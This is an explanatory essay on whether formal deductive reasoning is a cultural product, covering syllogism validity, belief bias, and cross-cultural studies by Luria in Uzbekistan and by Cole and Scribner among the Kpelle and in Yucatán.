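# Is Logical Reasoning Learned from Culture, and Can It Still Be a Norm?

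## What is formal logical reasoning, and what would make it a product of culture?

Formal logical reasoning is deliberately drawing the conclusions that follow from the form of stated premises, while setting aside what one knows about their content. Mathematicians do it when they prove theorems, and schoolchildren do it when a teacher asks them to suppose that a train leaves at noon. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria recalled in *The Making of Mind* that many psychologists of his day considered drawing such conclusions "a basic property of human consciousness". In 1931 and 1932, he put simple logic puzzles to villagers in Central Asia, and many of those without schooling declined to answer from the premises. Psychologists, anthropologists, historians and philosophers have argued ever since over whether people everywhere reason this way, whether they have to learn it, and what the answer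 means for logic as a standard of good thinking.

### Inference, reasoning and logic

An inference is any step from some information to a further belief or expectation. Mercier and Sperber point out in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that it need not be deliberate or even conscious, since perception and bodily movement also depend on inferences. Someone who hears tyres on gravel and expects a visitor has made an inference without noticing. Reasoning, on their account, is much narrower, and happens only when the premises come to mind along with the conclusion, as reasons for accepting it. *Reasoning and Argumentation* (Mercier, 2025), an encyclopedia entry, describes reasoning as a private mental act and keeps the word "argumentation" for the exchange of reasons between at least two people. Western writers mostly treated the two as the same thing until Descartes and his successors began to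 describe reasoning as something done privately in the mind.

Reasoning is a psychological process, whereas logic is the abstract theory of what follows from what, as the philosopher Schechter explains in *Deductive Reasoning*. People confuse the two because a logical rule can describe a creature's behavior even if the creature doesn't reason by that rule. An ape that sees that one of two cups is empty and reaches for the other behaves as if it had reasoned "A or B; not A; so B". Perhaps it did, or perhaps it just avoids empty cups. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, argues that researchers need to distinguish logic from reasoning when deciding what would count as observing a deduction. Likewise, sensible behavior in humans doesn't prove that they had a rule in mind.

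### A valid argument about bears

A syllogism is a short argument with two premises and a conclusion. The best-known one in this field is Luria's. The interviewer told a villager that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya, a Russian archipelago in the Arctic Ocean, is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears there were. The full argument looks like this:

| In words | With letters | In symbols |
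|---|---|---|
| All bears of the far north are white. | All A are B. | ∀x (Ax → Bx) |
| All bears of Novaya Zemlya are bears of the far north. | All C are A. | ∀x (Cx → Ax) |
| So all bears of Novaya Zemlya are white. | So all C are B. | ∀x (Cx → Bx) |

The sign ∀x means "for every x", and the arrow means "if … then". The top line reads, "For every x, if x is a bear of the far north, then x is white." The listener has to make the small inference from "Novaya Zemlya is in the far north" to the middle line unaided.

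An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. To test for validity, one tries to describe a situation in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails. To test the argument in the table, suppose a brown bear lives on Novaya Zemlya. If the second premise is true, that bear lives in the far north, so the first premise is false. The same reasoning applies to any bear that isn't white, so we can tell that the argument is valid without observing any bears.

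Validity does not depend on whether the premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives a valid argument with the same form as the one about bears: all toasters are made of gold, all things made of gold are time-travel devices, so all toasters are time-travel devices. An argument can also be invalid even if its conclusion is true. All popes reside at the Vatican and John Paul II resided there, but it does not follow that he was a pope, even though he was. The same reasoning would make the Earth a basketball, because all basketballs are round and so is the Earth.

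A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are also true. Luria's syllogism is unsound because its first premise is, strictly, false. The bears of Novaya Zemlya are white, but brown bears live in the Arctic parts of Russia and North America. A villager who protested that there are different sorts of bears had a fair point about soundness, but the interviewer was asking about validity.

Most logicians think an argument's form is what makes it valid, but some disagree. The *Internet Encyclopedia* notes a difficult case, "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married". The conclusion seems unavoidable, although the surface form, "x is F, so x is not G", does not guarantee it. Some reply that the argument has a hidden premise about bachelors. The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, in *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction*, takes the minority view and treats logical forms as convenient devices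 for tracking validity with less effort. The question about culture does not depend on settling this disagreement, because a person who answers "white" from the wording alone is doing the same thing on either view.

### Three marks of deduction

Deduction is reasoning that aims at valid arguments. Dutilh Novaes identifies three features of deduction: the conclusion follows necessarily, each step is easy to follow, and the reasoner sets aside any belief or disbelief in the premises.

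Necessity separates deduction from induction, in which the premises support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Even if every swan observed so far is white, there may be a black one somewhere. Necessity also makes deduction monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid. If C holds in every situation in which A and B hold, then it holds in every situation in which A, B and a further premise D hold, because A and B hold in all of those situations.

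In ordinary reasoning, by contrast, new information can overturn a conclusion even when the evidence for it still holds. If a friend's car is in the drive, you might conclude that she is at home. If a neighbour then mentions that she left by train, you drop that conclusion, although the car is still there. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible, and Dutilh Novaes reports that it has become a prominent view, though probably not a unanimous one, that much human reasoning is defeasible, in law and science as well as in everyday life.

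Perspicuity, her term for how easy an argument is to follow, concerns what the argument does for its audience. Suppose someone writes down the axioms of arithmetic and, on the next line, Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s at enormous length. No counterexample exists, but no mathematician would accept the two lines as a proof, because they don't show how the theorem follows from the axioms. Of the three marks, this is the most familiar from everyday life. Anyone who has explained a route or a disputed bill has gone step by step and adjusted the size of the steps to the listener.

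Setting belief aside, or belief-bracketing, means accepting a premise for the sake of argument without believing it. Dutilh Novaes suggests telling high-school students that the following is a perfectly good deduction: all cows are blue, all blue things are made of stone, so all cows are made of stone. Most will be mildly indignant. Even when researchers tell people to judge validity alone, they tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject those with unbelievable ones, an effect psychologists call belief bias. Validity still has some influence, since people accept valid arguments more often than invalid ones whether or not the conclusion is believable.

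Reasoning from premises without vouching for them is the feature of formal reasoning that looks strangest from the standpoint of daily life. In conversation, people normally vouch for the premises they state, and the natural response to a doubtful one is to dispute it. But mathematicians have to reason from claims that may be false. They worked out what the ABC conjecture, a deep claim about whole numbers, would imply while its truth was still open. Schools also expect pupils to accept a premise for the sake of the exercise, even if they doubt that a real shopkeeper would sell sixty melons to one customer.

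Defeasible reasoning shows that necessity, like belief-bracketing, is unusual, and which of the two people find difficult depends on who they are. In a 2012 blog post, *The phylogeny and ontogeny of deductive reasoning*, Dutilh Novaes observes that university students, the usual subjects of reasoning experiments, depart from textbook logic mostly over necessity but readily accept odd premises. She suspects that this result depends on the choice of subjects, since undergraduates have had a dozen years of practice at taking a teacher's premises as given. If she is right, psychologists who study reasoning mainly in students would take belief-bracketing for granted and not notice that it had been taught.

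### Four things that culture might supply

Cultural contingency is the claim that a way of thinking exists because of a particular cultural history and could have been absent or different. Applied to logic, it covers four claims, and some could be true while others are false.

The boldest claim is that people without the right history lack the capacity to draw conclusions like the one about the bears, or gain it only through training. Evidence for this would have to come from people who understood the task, were willing to cooperate, and still failed. Luria's own summary is evidence against a sweeping version, because he reported that villagers who could not read drew the implied conclusions correctly when the facts directly concerned them.

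A well-known armchair argument against the view that formal logical reasoning is a product of culture comes from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, who wrote that it becomes much harder to see how humans devised logic and mathematics if they could not deduce beforehand. Dutilh Novaes replies in the 2012 post that birds did not need fully formed wings before they could fly. She argues that precursors would have been enough, and that the practice and the skill could have developed together. She compares deduction to writing, which takes long training but draws on abilities that everyone has. A commenter objected that she had misread Johnson-Laird, who credits ordinary people only with a basic grasp of validity and a search for counterexamples, without formal rules. The disagreement depends largely on what "deduce" means, since a person who drops a conclusion on hearing a counterexample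 can deduce in this basic sense but may not have learned to deduce by formal rules.

A milder claim concerns habit: people everywhere can infer, but only some have learned to reason from premises alone. The psychologists Cole and Scribner (1974) called a readiness to approach a task in a certain way a "set". They wrote that something in Western-style schooling changes the set people bring to verbal logic problems, so that they answer according to logical relations rather than factual content. Two populations with identical capacities could differ in this way. Luria concluded that the villagers he studied had not acquired the syllogism as a device for drawing inferences, which falls somewhere between the claim about habit and the claim about capacity.

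There is also explicit theory, the written study of which arguments are valid and why. Few would dispute that it has a particular history. The first mature example in the Greek tradition is Aristotle's *Prior Analytics*, which Dutilh Novaes traces to the debating practices of Plato's Academy. But people spoke grammatically long before anyone wrote a grammar, and the lack of a logic textbook is similarly weak evidence about a population's ability to infer.

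Lastly, a community may have a social rule that in certain settings people ought to answer from the premises alone. Teachers enforce such a rule with marks. Elsewhere, someone who states the colour of bears he has never seen might look foolish. The evidence for such a rule is what people praise and criticise, and test scores are a poor guide to that.

People arguing about logic and culture often confuse these claims. Some treat different answers to a puzzle as different capacities, or assume that because a theory of logic began in Greece, the ability to reason logically did too. Others show that infants or apes can draw inferences and conclude that the rule about reasoning from the premises alone must also be universal.

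### Competence and performance

Competence is what a person is able to do, and performance is what the person does in a given task. Samuels, Stich and Faucher (1999), in *Reason and Rationality*, trace this distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky. On Chomsky's view, a speaker has an unconscious grammar, but memory, attention, drink and fatigue also affect what the speaker says and accepts. In one example from the paper, English grammar permits "What what what he wanted cost would buy in Germany was amazing", but nearly every English speaker rejects it, which is an error of performance. By analogy, people may have a "psycho-logic", a set of inner rules for reasoning, that their answers only imperfectly reflect.

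Experiments with educated subjects show why the analogy is appealing. In a task that Peter Wason devised, four cards show D, K, 3 and 7, and the subject must decide which ones to turn over to check that every card with a D has a 3 on its back. The answer is D and 7. Only about 10% get it right, according to Schechter's survey. When Richard Griggs and James Cox asked subjects to play police officers checking that beer drinkers were over 19, 74% picked the right cards, the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old. Because the tasks are so similar, subjects may have had the competence all along, with the letters and numbers hiding it, but the tasks also differ in that the first asks whether a rule is true and the second asks who is breaking it.

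Dutilh Novaes is unconvinced by the appeal to performance because the gap between the supposed competence and the actual answers is much larger in deduction than in speech. Her worry seems right, since anyone can excuse any failure as mere performance. The distinction can still be useful, but only if researchers say beforehand which further result would make them give up the claim that people have the competence.

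### Habits and norms

A regularity is a pattern in how people reason, while a norm is a standard for how they ought to reason. Samuels and colleagues separate a descriptive project, which finds out how people reason, from a normative one, which works out what correct reasoning would be, and an evaluative one, which compares the two. Schechter cites a pooled analysis of 65 studies in which 97% of subjects accepted the valid step from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", while 63% also accepted the invalid step from "if p then q" and "q" to "p". Both figures describe regularities, and the second step is still invalid even though most subjects accepted it.

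The comparison with language fails when we ask which rules are right. It makes no sense to ask whether French or Chinese grammar is right, but if two peoples had different inner rules of reasoning, it would seem to make sense to ask whose were better. Samuels and colleagues connect this with a long-standing philosophical intuition that the norms of reason bind every thinker, in every place and time. Most philosophers agree that logic supplies some such norm, but it is hard to state. The philosopher Gilbert Harman pointed out that the norm cannot be "Believe whatever follows from your beliefs", because someone who notices that an absurdity follows from her beliefs should usually give up one of those beliefs.

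Suppose the claim about habit is true, and people reason from premises alone because they were taught to. Can a learned habit then supply a norm? If the main evidence for a rule of inference is that trained people find it compelling, the rule may only reflect their training. But any argument for a rule of inference has to use some rule of inference, and it is not obvious what we could start from other than the rules that trained people find compelling.

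A separate question is whether people should become less committed to a norm they already accept when they learn where it came from. Table manners and long division both have histories. A traveller who learns that a table manner is local may reasonably drop it abroad, but nobody expects long division to give different answers in another country. Logical relativists, who hold that each culture determines for itself what counts as correct inference, think logic is more like table manners, while their opponents think it is like long division.

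## What happened when adults who had never been to school were given syllogisms?

Luria went to Central Asia because of a dispute that had gone on for about twenty years with hardly any evidence. The French philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl called the thinking of "primitive" peoples "prelogical". In his view, each society gives its members "collective representations", shared beliefs that shape how they think. In societies without writing, he thought, these beliefs made people indifferent to contradictions and led them to explain natural events by mystical forces.

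The English ethnographer and psychologist W. H. R. Rivers replied that the laws of thought are the same everywhere, but that peoples differ in how they classify the world. Someone who classes whales as fish, for example, may conclude that whales have gills. The conclusion is false because the classification is wrong, but the reasoning is valid. The anthropologist Franz Boas had already denied, in 1911, that everyday beliefs tell us anything about how people think. Cole, Gay and colleagues (1971), in *The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking*, describe Boas's argument as the first serious challenge to the idea of a primitive mentality.

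Neither Lévy-Bruhl nor his critics had suitable data. He relied on anecdotes from explorers and missionaries, and his critics read the same material as evidence that people everywhere reason by the same laws. An anecdote about a strange belief can't settle the matter, because it doesn't show how anyone got from one belief to the next. With a syllogism, the experimenter supplies the premises and knows what follows from them.

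Luria (1974), in *Cognitive Development*, credited Lévy-Bruhl with being the first to treat logical thinking as a product of history. But he thought Lévy-Bruhl should have looked at people's work instead of their magical beliefs, and he remarked that people who really thought "prelogically" would "scarcely have survived for a single day". Luria planned the expedition with his colleague Lev Vygotsky, who was too ill with tuberculosis to go. They supposed that new kinds of work, schooling and public life would produce new kinds of thinking. In a 1931 notice, quoted in *On One Expedition for the Study of Cognitive Processes*, Luria said he meant to record changes due to "higher and more complex forms of economic life", so he set out expecting to find improvement.

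### Five groups and a tea house

The Soviet state was then collectivising farms and opening schools in villages where almost nobody could read. Luria compared five groups of people in Uzbekistan and neighbouring Kirghizia, now Kyrgyzstan:

| Group | Way of life | Schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Women in remote villages | Secluded, with no part in the new public life | Illiterate |
| Peasants in remote villages | Farmed for themselves, outside the collectives | Illiterate |
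| Women on short courses for kindergarten teachers | Entering new public work | As a rule none before the course, and almost no training in reading |
| Collective-farm workers and young people | Planned production, shared out labour, kept track of output | Brief courses; many barely literate |
| Women at a teachers' school | Students | Two or three years |

Luria assumed that only the last three groups had lived through changes that could alter the form of their thinking. Separate results for the women on the kindergarten courses could have helped to distinguish the effect of schooling from that of new kinds of work, because these women had joined the new economy but had hardly been to school.

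Luria feared that a stranger with a test would make villagers suspicious and that their answers would then misrepresent what they could do. His team therefore began with long conversations in tea houses or around evening campfires, and gradually introduced prepared problems that resembled riddles the villagers knew. Women interviewed the women, since no man could enter their quarters. Two or three other people usually listened and joined in, while an assistant took notes nearby. After each answer, the interviewer asked for reasons or brought up an imaginary opponent who had answered differently. Michael Cole, the American psychologist who edited the English edition of *Cognitive Development*, wrote in his foreword that he knew of no other cross-cultural work that used these methods. However, when villagers discussed a problem together, their answers were not independent, so agreement among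 several of them may reflect only one person's opinion.

Before the syllogisms, the team asked people to sort objects. Rakmat, an illiterate peasant of thirty, looked at drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and insisted that all four belonged together, since tools are no use without wood. When the interviewer told him that another man had picked out the three tools, Rakmat guessed that the man had plenty of firewood. He agreed that no single word covers both wheels and pliers but still kept them together, because you may need pliers to tighten something in a wheel. People with only a year or two of schooling sorted by category. For instance, they set a wagon apart from a camel, a sheep and a horse because the others were animals. Luria reasoned that people who group things by practical use may also draw conclusions from practical experience instead of from a stated premise.

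### Repeating the premises

Luria had people repeat each syllogism before answering, because he worried that they might forget or alter a premise and then answer a different question. The unschooled villagers often failed to repeat them correctly. In one case he told them that precious metals do not rust and that gold is a precious metal, and asked whether gold rusts. One person repeated this as two questions, whether precious metals rust and whether gold rusts. Another began by stating that precious metals do rust. A third said that these things are all precious, that gold is also precious, and asked whether it rusts. All three left out the premise that precious metals do not rust, and nothing about gold follows from what remains.

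*Does The Hedgehog Climb Trees?* (1998), a conference paper on styles of reasoning, reproduces a harder example from Luria's book. Participants heard that white bears exist only where it is very cold and silk cocoons only where it is very hot, and were then asked whether any places have both. One villager's version of this was that a country had white bears and white snow, and could white silk grow there? Participants with some schooling repeated the syllogisms easily.

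Luria concluded that the villagers had heard the syllogisms as separate sentences, not as arguments. (Sylvia Scribner later studied how people recall syllogisms.) After that, his team worked through syllogisms with people before testing their deductions, and stressed that the premises were general and belonged together. The people who refused to draw conclusions in these tests had therefore already had some help with the form of the task.

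### Cotton in England, bears in Novaya Zemlya

Luria wrote two kinds of syllogism. The first kind applied a principle the villagers knew from their own fields to a place they did not know. For example, he told them that cotton grows where it is hot and dry and that England is cold and damp, then asked whether cotton can grow there. In the second kind, such as the puzzle about the bears of Novaya Zemlya, their experience could not help them.

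People in the most isolated villages often declined to answer even the question about cotton, saying they had never been to England. After a long discussion and a request to go by the words alone, some reluctantly agreed that cotton should not grow there. They almost entirely refused to answer the question about bears. Several said they had never been to the north, and one advised the interviewer to ask people who had.

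The longest exchange Luria printed is with a 37-year-old villager. The interviewer told him that cotton can grow only where it is hot and dry, and that England is cold and damp. He answered that he had been only in the Kashgar country and knew nothing beyond it. Pressed to say what followed from the interviewer's words, he replied, "If it's cold there, it won't grow." But he would not say whether England was cold, saying that his people had never been anywhere. Asked about the bears, he said that he had seen a black one and that each locality has its own animals. "We always speak only of what we see," he explained. He said that a man of sixty or eighty who had seen a white bear might be believed, but he had not seen one himself. A young Uzbek who was listening then said, "From your words it means that bears there are white." The interviewer asked the older man which of them was right. He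 answered, "What I know, I say, and nothing beyond that!"

This man could follow an argument. He accepted that cotton will not grow where it is cold, and he stated correctly what would follow if England were cold, but he wouldn't take the interviewer's word for the weather there. When asked about the bears, he offered his own general rule that animals vary with the place, which is true but doesn't help answer the question.

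The cotton puzzle also has a flaw, which shows up in symbols. Let Hx mean "x is hot and dry" and Cx mean "cotton grows in x". England is not hot and dry.

| Wording of the premise | In symbols | Does "cotton does not grow in England" follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton grows where it is hot and dry. | ∀x (Hx → Cx) | No. Cotton might also grow in other climates. |
| Cotton grows only where it is hot and dry. | ∀x (Cx → Hx) | Yes. If it grew in England, England would be hot and dry. |

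Luria's memoir gives the puzzle in both wordings. The 37-year-old villager got the valid one. Anyone who declined to answer the invalid one was logically right, although none of the villagers Luria quoted gave that as a reason. The bear syllogism doesn't have this problem.

Luria offered three explanations for the refusals. The villagers distrusted premises that did not come from their own experience, so they would not reason from them. They also took general premises, such as "all bears there are white", as remarks about particular bears. For both reasons, he thought, they treated the syllogism as three unconnected statements and could only guess or fall back on what they knew.

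The educated participants, by contrast, gave the expected answer at once, even when the premises were false or had nothing to do with their lives. Luria's memoir describes this without counts and compares only two groups, the non-literate peasants and the educated. Cole and Scribner's 1974 book *Culture and Thought* groups people a little differently. It reports that almost all the unschooled peasants outside the collectives refused the unfamiliar problems, while people from the same villages who had a little schooling, or who helped to plan collective farming, accepted them and answered correctly. If people with planning experience but no schooling did as well as those who had been to school, school would not be the only way to learn to answer like this. But schooling and planning experience usually went together in Luria's groups, so the published comparison can't separate their effects.

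Cole and Scribner also wrote that people had no difficulty with the familiar problems, whereas Luria described people as reluctant to answer even about cotton. This is probably because the examples differed. Cole and Scribner's example is about cotton in a hot and humid village, and people who answered it tended to add that they knew this for themselves. A villager could check that conclusion against his own fields, which he could not do for Luria's example about England.

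### The Kpelle of Liberia

In the 1960s and early 1970s, Michael Cole, John Gay, Joseph Glick and Donald Sharp worked among the Kpelle, a farming people of Liberia. Their verbal problems, unlike Luria's, were about familiar things, which makes the comparison more useful. The interviewer was a local Kpelle man, and the respondents in the exchanges that Cole and Scribner reprint were respected village elders.

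In one problem, Spider and Black Deer always eat together, Spider is eating, and the question is whether Black Deer is eating. The elder asked whether they were in the bush, then protested that he had not been there and could not answer the question. When the interviewer insisted, he said that Black Deer was eating, explaining that black deer walk about all day eating leaves, rest for a while and then get up to eat again. The answer is correct, but he based it on what he knew about deer, not on the premises.

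In another problem, the Town Chief gets vexed whenever either of two men, Flumo or Yakpalo, drinks cane juice. Yakpalo is drinking some and Flumo is not, so the chief must be vexed. The elder said that he was not, because people don't get vexed with two persons at once, and because Flumo makes trouble when he drinks while Yakpalo just goes to sleep. Cole and Scribner reconstructed his reasoning as an argument: Yakpalo's drinking gives nobody a hard time, people do not get vexed when nobody gives them a hard time, so the chief is not vexed at Yakpalo. That argument is valid, but the elder had replaced the interviewer's premise with ones he thought true.

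Traditional adults answered 33 percent of the problems correctly, and they gave the wrong reason for most of their correct answers, as Black Deer did. Young adults in high school got 90 percent right and gave reasons much as Western students would. The printed examples are all yes-or-no questions, on which guessing would be right about half the time. A score of 33 percent therefore suggests that the traditional adults were following a consistent policy, which often led away from the answer scored as correct, rather than guessing.

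High-school students differ from village elders in age as well as in schooling, so the team also tested children aged 10 to 14. Those who had never been to school answered like the traditional adults, and those who had reached the third grade answered more like the high-school students. Because these children were roughly the same age, their results are better evidence for an effect of school than the gap between 33 and 90 percent.

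The same team found that scores can depend heavily on the materials. They borrowed a metal box with three panels from American research on children. Pressing a button on one side panel produced a marble, and pressing the button on the other produced a ball bearing. Only one of them released a small prize when dropped into the middle panel. The team taught each step separately, then opened all three panels to see whether people would combine the steps. Only 15 percent of unschooled Kpelle in their late teens went straight to the right sequence, and many people seemed afraid of the apparatus. Cole and colleagues then rebuilt the problem with two matchboxes, each holding a key, and a locked box with candy inside. This time 80 percent of unschooled adults went straight to the solution.

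The second version was easier because people were familiar with its first step. When the team mixed the parts of the two tasks in several combinations, already knowing that keys open locks added little. American first-graders also did better when they began with matchboxes, so the strange equipment had hindered them too. A low score on one version of a reasoning task is therefore poor evidence that people can't make the inference. These results don't show that the Kpelle could solve verbal syllogisms, which pose a different sort of problem.

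### Two suitors, money and sickness

John Gay, one of the four, set a logical problem inside a folk tale. Two men, Flumo and Yakpalo, want to marry the same girl, and they threaten to kill her father if he refuses them both. Flumo tells him that he must take money and sickness. Yakpalo tells him that he must take money or sickness. Which man should get the daughter? The father does better with Yakpalo, because "or" lets him take the money and leave the sickness. Gay varied the gifts, and the better choice varied with them:

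| Gifts on offer | Better suitor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two good things | The one who says "and" | The father gets both |
| One good thing and one bad | The one who says "or" | He can take only the good one |
| Two bad things | The one who says "or" | He suffers only one |

Choosing well across the variations requires understanding how "and" differs from "or". Gay gave the problems to two groups of non-literate Kpelle adults, one aged 18 to 25 and one aged 40 to 50, to Kpelle high-school students, and to 36 American college students. All the groups gave the same percentage of wrong answers. The Americans gave more right answers because Gay scored about a fifth of the replies in each Kpelle group as irrelevant. Almost all the irrelevant replies came when both gifts were bad. One was that the father would rather die than accept either man.

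Cole and Scribner conclude that the Kpelle were as able to avoid errors as the Americans but preferred a socially proper answer to making the best of a bad bargain. The high-school students gave as many irrelevant replies as the villagers, although students like them had answered 90 percent of the verbal problems correctly. School had taught young Kpelle to accept the terms of a puzzle about who was eating, but apparently not the terms of one about giving away a daughter for sickness. If so, what they had learned applied only to certain kinds of question. However, Gay's tale tests only the words that join statements, so it is little evidence about reasoning with "all" and "some", which Luria's syllogisms require.

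### Yucatán

Age and schooling are hard to separate wherever schools are new, because the educated are mostly young. In *Education and Cognitive Development*, Sharp, Cole and Lave (1979) combined experiments with a social survey of Mayan and Spanish-speaking villagers in Yucatán, Mexico, to work out how much of people's performance depends on age and how much on education.

The results for syllogisms resembled those from Liberia. According to *Does The Hedgehog Climb Trees?*, people with enough education would treat a syllogism "as a logical puzzle", complete in itself, while the less educated fitted the premises to their earlier experience. Sharp and colleagues also examined what determines how far people go in school, which matters for all the comparisons in this field because nobody assigned villagers to school at random. Children who stay at school may come from richer families, or may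 already be more willing to go along with an adult's odd questions, so part of the difference between schooled and unschooled adults could predate schooling.

### How far to trust Luria

Luria's study is the most famous of these and the weakest as an experiment. He printed conversations at length but gave few numbers, and Cole's foreword reports that he considered the book an account of a long pilot project that nobody can repeat. Luria chose which conversations to print, so readers can't tell how typical the man of 37 was.

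The setting of Luria's interviews is another worry. His team arrived during forced collectivisation and asked peasants questions whose purpose they can't have understood. Luria wrote of Uzbekistan that "people oppressed one day enjoyed a free existence the next", which suggests he was not a neutral observer. A villager who said he spoke only of what he had seen may have been describing how he reasoned, but that was also a safe answer to give a visitor from Moscow. When the interviewer asked what his words implied about the bears, the man of 37 began his answer with "our tsar isn't like yours". The Kpelle results make this worry less serious. The interviewer in Liberia was local and no one was taking away the elders' land, yet the elder who heard about Spider and Black Deer objected, like the Uzbek villagers, that he had not been there.

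Politics also delayed the book. When Luria described his findings in Moscow, critics complained that they insulted the national minorities whose progress he had meant to celebrate, and one attack appeared in print in 1934. The full account did not come out in Russian until 1974, or in English until 1976. So for about forty years, while the villagers could still have been interviewed again, psychologists could not examine his procedures.

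As part of the same project, Luria showed people visual illusions, such as two equal lines that look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. He reported that illiterate villagers were much less prone to them, and telegraphed Vygotsky that the Uzbeks had no illusions. Kurt Koffka, a German psychologist who took part in that work, disagreed with his interpretation. In 2021, psychologists published a test of the claim on 161 adults in Chennai, India, who ranged from completely illiterate to highly literate. They included control pictures without the misleading parts, and found no meaningful effect of literacy on whether people saw the illusions.

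The control pictures matter because a confused person can seem immune to an illusion. Suppose two lines are equal but look unequal. Someone who sees the illusion says "unequal" every time, while someone who is baffled by the test and answers at random says "equal" half the time and so seems free of the illusion. The confusion can be detected only because the baffled person also does badly on the control pictures. Luria's syllogisms are less open to this objection, because he compared familiar with unfamiliar content and because people explained why they declined to answer. The failure in Chennai is a reason to be careful with Luria's claims in general, but it has no direct bearing on the villagers' answers about bears.

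*A reproduction of Luria's expedition to central Asia* (Glozman, 2018) does not answer the question either. Glozman's team tested ten nomadic herders and twenty villagers in northern Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East. All 30 had been to primary school, and some were children. The team used Luria's sorting task but no syllogisms. Some herders sorted as Rakmat had, grouping a hat with a man and a dog because a man wears a hat and people make hats from dog fur. Glozman concluded that living conditions matter more for reasoning than level of education. She reported that 25 percent of the herders sorted this way, but 25 percent of ten is not a whole number, so the figure must be based on fewer than ten people. The study suggests little more than that some people still sort by practical use after going to school.

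### What holds up

The main finding about syllogisms has held up much better. When unschooled adults in Uzbekistan, Liberia and Mexico could not check a premise for themselves, they tended to answer from what they knew or decline to answer. The interviewers worked in different languages and under very different governments, so local circumstances are unlikely to explain the pattern. *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises*, a later paper in *Psychological Science*, found the same bias in illiterate adults when the experimenters gave them only a minimal prompt.

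The amount of schooling needed to change the pattern is less certain. Luria thought that a year or two was enough, and the Kpelle children had changed by the third grade. But in the *Psychological Science* paper, adults with limited schooling showed the same bias as illiterate people when given a minimal prompt.

None of the researchers who tested for Lévy-Bruhl's prelogical mind found it. Cole and Scribner found no example of thinking that violated the law of contradiction, and they judged that the Kpelle's errors had the same kinds of main sources as those of American college students. Rivers's view holds up better, but different categories don't explain the refusals either, since the villager of 37 knew what a bear was. He and the interviewer disagreed about whether to reason from a stranger's statement.

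Luria believed that schooled villagers had acquired new modes of thought. Cole, in his foreword, was more inclined to think that they had begun to apply their existing modes to a new kind of problem. Both men would have predicted the scores the researchers found, so the scores alone don't show which of them was right.

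## Did unschooled adults lack the ability, or did they refuse the task?

Luria and Cole could both explain the low scores, so later researchers examined how much of a problem people could repeat, what reasons they gave, and whether their answers changed when the experimenter changed only the setting or the wording. Three explanations were possible. The villagers may have been unable to draw a conclusion from statements they couldn't check. They may have been able to, but unwilling to do it on a stranger's unsupported word. Or they may have understood the sentences differently from the interviewer and reasoned sensibly from what they took him to mean.

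| Explanation | What people do when they try to answer from the premises | What happens when only the setting or wording changes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | They often go wrong | Scores hardly move |
| Unwillingness | They get the answer right | Scores rise once accepting the premises carries no risk |
| A different reading | Their answers follow from the sentences as they understood them | Scores depend on words such as "if" and "all", for educated people too |

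More than one of these could be true, even of the same villager.

### How much of the problem people took in

Sylvia Scribner, who worked with Cole in Liberia, started from Luria's observation that villagers garbled the premises when they repeated them. She asked each person to answer a problem, give a reason and then recall the problem. She then read the problem aloud again slowly and asked the person to repeat it immediately. In *Culture and Thought*, she and Cole report that the second recall was often no more complete or accurate than the first.

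One problem was about a chief whose brother gave him either a goat or a chicken. The brother did not give him a goat, so did he give him a chicken? One person said yes, explaining, "I know he gave it to him." When recalling the problem, this person said that the brother would give the chief a goat, and that if he did not give a goat he would give a chicken. After the problem was reread, the person recalled it the same way.

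Part of this is good logic. "A goat or a chicken" means the same as "if not a goat, then a chicken," so the person had understood the more complicated premise and reworded it. But the person had replaced the simple premise, that there was no goat, with its opposite. Nothing about a chicken follows from the changed premises. The answer "yes" was correct, but Cole and Scribner call it essentially arbitrary.

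The premises of another problem were that some *kwi* (Western) people are wealthy and that all wealthy people are powerful, and the question was whether some *kwi* people are powerful. The person who answered "yes" left out the second premise both times and stated as a fact that the *kwi* have power. The *kwi* did have power in Liberia, so this person could have answered correctly without hearing the problem.

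Mercier (2011), in *On the Universality of Argumentative Reasoning*, takes the poor recall as a sign that people would not put much effort into the experimenter's task. That may explain the first attempt, but it explains the second less well, because repeating two sentences a moment after hearing them takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to believing them. Haan (2007), in *How illiterates interpret syllogistic problems*, a master's thesis from Amsterdam, warns against blaming everything on memory. People who don't see that the premises belong together have nothing to help them remember both, so poor recall could be a result of their difficulty with the problem as well as a cause. On either view, many people were not working on the problem the experimenter thought she had set.

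### Empiric and theoretic answers

Scribner also coded the reasons people gave. She called a reason theoretic if it explicitly tied the conclusion to the information in the premises, and empiric if it appealed to what the person knew or believed. She coded irrelevant or idiosyncratic reasons as arbitrary, and at first she put "don't know" in that category too. In one problem, all Kpelle men are rice farmers, Mr Smith is not a rice farmer, and the question is whether he is a Kpelle man. One villager gave an empiric answer, saying that he had never laid eyes on Mr Smith. When the interviewer told him just to think about the statement, he said, "If I know him in person, I can answer that question", but that since he did not, he could not.

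Counihan (2008), in *Looking for logic in all the wrong places*, a doctoral thesis on literacy and reasoning, reprints Scribner's results:

| Kind of reason | Kpelle villagers | Kpelle students | American students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | 22.3% | 75.0% | 82.3% |
| Empiric | 68.1% | 21.9% | 3.1% |
| Arbitrary | 9.6% | 3.1% | 14.6% |

According to Mercier, in Scribner's work with the Maya of Mexico and the Vai of Liberia, less than 2 percent of the wrong answers came with a theoretic justification, meaning one that argued from the premises. People who gave such justifications almost always got the problem right, but typically fewer than a third of the participants gave them, which is why overall scores were so low. Mercier thinks this shows "conclusively" that people's reasoning was sound and that they were merely unwilling to start.

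Scribner's coding doesn't show conclusively whether unschooled adults lacked the ability or refused the task. If a hundred villagers could all draw the inference but only thirty were willing to reason from a stranger's premises, those thirty would answer correctly and cite the premises, and the other seventy would answer from experience. The coding would produce the same figures if only thirty could draw the inference and the other seventy fell back on experience because they had nothing else to go on. Also, people gave their reasons after their answers, and someone who has reached a wrong conclusion will rarely find a premise to support it.

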